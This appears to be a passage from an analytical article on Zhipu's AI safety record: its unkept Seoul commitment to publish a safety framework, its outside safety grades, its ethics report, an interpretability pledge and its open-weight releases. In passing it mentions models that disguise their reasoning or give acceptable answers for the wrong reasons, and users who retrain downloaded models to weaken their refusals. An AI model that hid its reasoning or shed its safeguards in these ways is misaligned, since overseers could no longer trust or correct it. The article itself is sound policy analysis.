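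The signature is still Zhang's strongest public position on risk, because by signing he accepted that developers should sometimes stop, but it does not bind Zhipu. The company's written promise to stop dates from May 2024.

### What Zhipu signed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral AI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

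Zhang spoke for Zhipu in the announcement, under the name Peng Zhang. He said that AGI could transform many parts of life and brought a "crucial responsibility" to ensure safety. He also said that developers must prioritise aligning AI with human values. He did not mention thresholds, publication or halting a model. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, particularly welcomed the promise to halt. The published list includes only organisations, so it does not show who at Zhipu approved the commitments.

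The full text, which appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered commitments. They are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them. Each company promised to:

- **Assess risks (I):** examine its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking foreseeable misuse into account.
- **Set thresholds (II):** state the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose that point, and monitor how close its models are.
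- **Mitigate (III):** explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including how it will protect the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models.
- **Hold back (IV):** set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot reduce the risk enough.
- **Improve (V):** keep investing in its ability to do all this.
- **Assign responsibility (VI):** give people defined roles and enough resources.
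- **Publish (VII and VIII):** tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

The companies also promised to show how they had done this by publishing a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

The thresholds matter most because the other promises depend on them. If a company never says which risks it considers intolerable, it cannot break its promise to hold back a model that poses them, and outsiders have no standard for checking its decisions.

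### The missing framework

Zhipu missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the framework was due, and found none published. Zhipu's share-sale announcement in July and Zhang's speech in November discussed safety but did not mention a framework.

The company told the Institute in a survey that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but no explicit public one. It added that the field was developing quickly and that much about the solutions remained uncertain. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had reported that Zhipu was developing such a plan, so the company may have done some of the work. Under the Seoul text, companies may withhold sensitive details from the public and share them with their home government instead, but they may not keep the whole framework private. They may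 change their approach if they publicly explain why.

Zhipu could argue that its models fall outside the commitments, which apply only to "frontier AI", defined in the text as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated Zhipu's June 2026 model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On a strict reading, GLM-5.2 fell short of the frontier. But Zhipu signed in 2024 as a frontier developer, and a company that plans to reach AGI should decide which risks are intolerable before it leads the world.

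Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 index were among the first Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks. Zhipu and France's Mistral have not, so the lack of a framework is not limited to Chinese companies.

Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee good conduct either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve frameworks that developers published after Seoul. Many were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 54%. The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

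Even so, those companies had written their promises down, so outsiders could see them retreat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes policies that set conditions for halting development and specify when the developer will run its tests. Zhipu has published no comparable text that outsiders could hold it to.

### Outside ratings

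The 2026 index gives Zhipu, listed as Z.ai, a D− with a score of 0.88 out of 4.3, ranking it fifth of nine companies. Anthropic came first with 2.66, and Alibaba Cloud was just behind Zhipu with 0.87.

| Domain | Zhipu's grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | No details of tests for biological or chemical risk |
| Current harms | C− | Above Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |
| Safety frameworks | D− | No framework; some credit for a safety team and signed commitments |
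| Existential safety | F | Little sign of a credible strategy |
| Governance and accountability | F | No published whistleblowing policy |
| Information sharing | D | No published system prompt or specification of model behaviour |

The risk assessment grade is the one most relevant to the Seoul promises. In the technical report for GLM-5, the flagship model that the panel considered, Zhipu reported a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can find security flaws in real software. A high score helps a company sell a coding model, but attackers can use the same skill. Zhipu did not say what score it would consider worrying, so the Institute did not count the result as a risk assessment.

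Zhipu also said in the survey that its safety team has at least ten technical staff and works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its restrictions. The team's stated remit does not include superalignment. Zhipu had about 1,000 employees at the end of 2025, so if the team is not much larger than ten, it makes up around 1% of the workforce.

The reviewers did praise Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers, and it was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. They also credited it with some safety research built into its products and some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. In the survey, Zhipu endorsed the principles that models should be trained to reason in ways people can read and that developers should avoid training that teaches a model to disguise its reasoning.

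Zhipu's score fell from the 1.12 it received in December 2025, but its safety work may not have got worse. The Institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two editions, and Zhipu came fifth both times. The Institute also gave Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek identical recommendations, which suggests that it had little evidence to tell them apart. The panel relies mostly on what companies disclose, so its grades can miss good work that a company keeps private, and they are a better guide to what Zhipu has shown the public than to how safe its models are.

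### The ethics report and Chinese law

Zhipu's fullest public account of its safety work is in its first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, which the board approved in March 2026. A Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee reviews models before development and before launch. Staff remove personal information and inappropriate content from the training data. During use, automated checks draw on a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, and an internal team attacks Zhipu's own systems to find weaknesses. Zhipu has a three-tier plan for security incidents and is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

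These measures partly fulfil the Seoul promises on risk assessment and responsibility, but they mostly concern what a model is allowed to say. The rules for data labellers follow China's "core socialist values", and Zhipu gives extra weight to mainstream media in the training data. This may be the closest Zhipu currently comes to Zhang's idea of writing ethics and law into a model, and it shows that those ethics can include the state's political preferences.

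The report does use the phrase "red lines" for Zhipu's bans on using its technology for lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance that violates citizens' privacy and other unethical purposes. These bans limit what customers may do, whereas a Seoul threshold concerns what a model is able to do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would cross a sensible threshold before anyone misused it. The ethics and security chapters set no such threshold. American officials have separately accused Zhipu of supporting the Chinese military, which the company denies.

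In Zhipu's defence, Chinese law already imposes duties that most American companies take on voluntarily, if at all. According to the Future of Life Institute, providers must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment before launch, label AI-generated content and keep records of where training data came from. They must also remove illegal content and report it to the authorities. Penalties under wider Chinese law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. A Chinese company may reasonably put more effort into following these rules than into voluntary commitments made at a summit abroad.

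But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the severe risks from frontier models that the Seoul commitments address, or sets out how a company should assess them. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance. Zhipu can therefore comply with Chinese law without deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The Institute's panel described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

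Zhipu has also joined a Chinese industry pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework of July 2025. Its signatories agree to set up procedures for security incidents, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and take part in international discussions on safety. One of the Institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic". They do not supply the framework that Zhipu still has to produce under the Seoul text.

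### Tang's interpretability pledge

Tang promised much more in a letter to staff in July 2026. According to National Business Daily, he especially emphasised "ultimate safety governance" and committed resources on the order of ten billion (no currency was given) to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to work out which parts of a neural network produce which behaviour. If they succeed, a developer might catch a model that gives acceptable answers for the wrong reasons, even when human judges cannot follow the model's work. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Tang also wants safety constraints to grow with a model's capabilities. Zhang proposed something similar in Changsha four months later.

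The pledge looks too large to be a separate safety budget. Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on all its research and development in 2025, so ten billion yuan would cover about three years of that spending. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), published two days after the letter, assigns 55% of the new money, about HK$17.3 billion, to research and development by the end of 2027. That sum must pay for new models, staff and computing power as well as safety. If the pledge was in yuan and came from this money, it would use well over half.

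In the announcement, the company names interpretability and superalignment as research goals and promises to hire more alignment specialists, but gives no separate figure for safety. Tang may have meant a much longer period or counted computing power that the company will also use to train models. Either way, the commitment to investors is firmer evidence than the letter, because the company has to account for how it uses the proceeds.

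Zhipu would still need thresholds even if it spent the full amount on interpretability. One of the Institute's reviewers objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". A company that finds a dangerous tendency in a model still has to decide whether to release the model.

### Open models

Tang also argues that openness itself makes AI safer. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that he told staff that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not technological barriers. Zhang's argument for open release, at least when he launched GLM-4.5 in 2025, was that it would encourage research.

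Tang's argument has some merit. Outside researchers can study an open model's internals, which they usually cannot do with a closed model, and a large number of them may find flaws that a small company team would miss. Open release also makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 for anyone to download and use commercially. CAISI published the kind of scrutiny Tang wants three weeks later, on 8 July, and found the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". If the testers had found an intolerable risk, Zhipu could have changed its own online service but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

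Zhipu also cannot apply most of the safeguards in its ethics report to those copies. A person running the model on private hardware can leave out the filter for sensitive terms and retrain the model to weaken its refusals. Zhipu cannot see what such a user does, so it has little chance of enforcing its red lines.

Zhipu would have a weak case if it argued that GLM-5.2 added little risk beyond that of existing open models, since CAISI judged it to be probably the most capable open model in the world when it came out. CAISI rated it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber tasks. Anthropic can monitor people who use Opus through its service and cut them off, but nobody can do that to someone running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

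An open developer therefore needs a threshold more than a closed one does, because it has to decide correctly before release. Zhang and Tang may not control that decision for long. Popa notes that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models. Such limits could stop Zhipu from releasing its next model abroad, but they would not affect the copies of GLM-5.2 already there.
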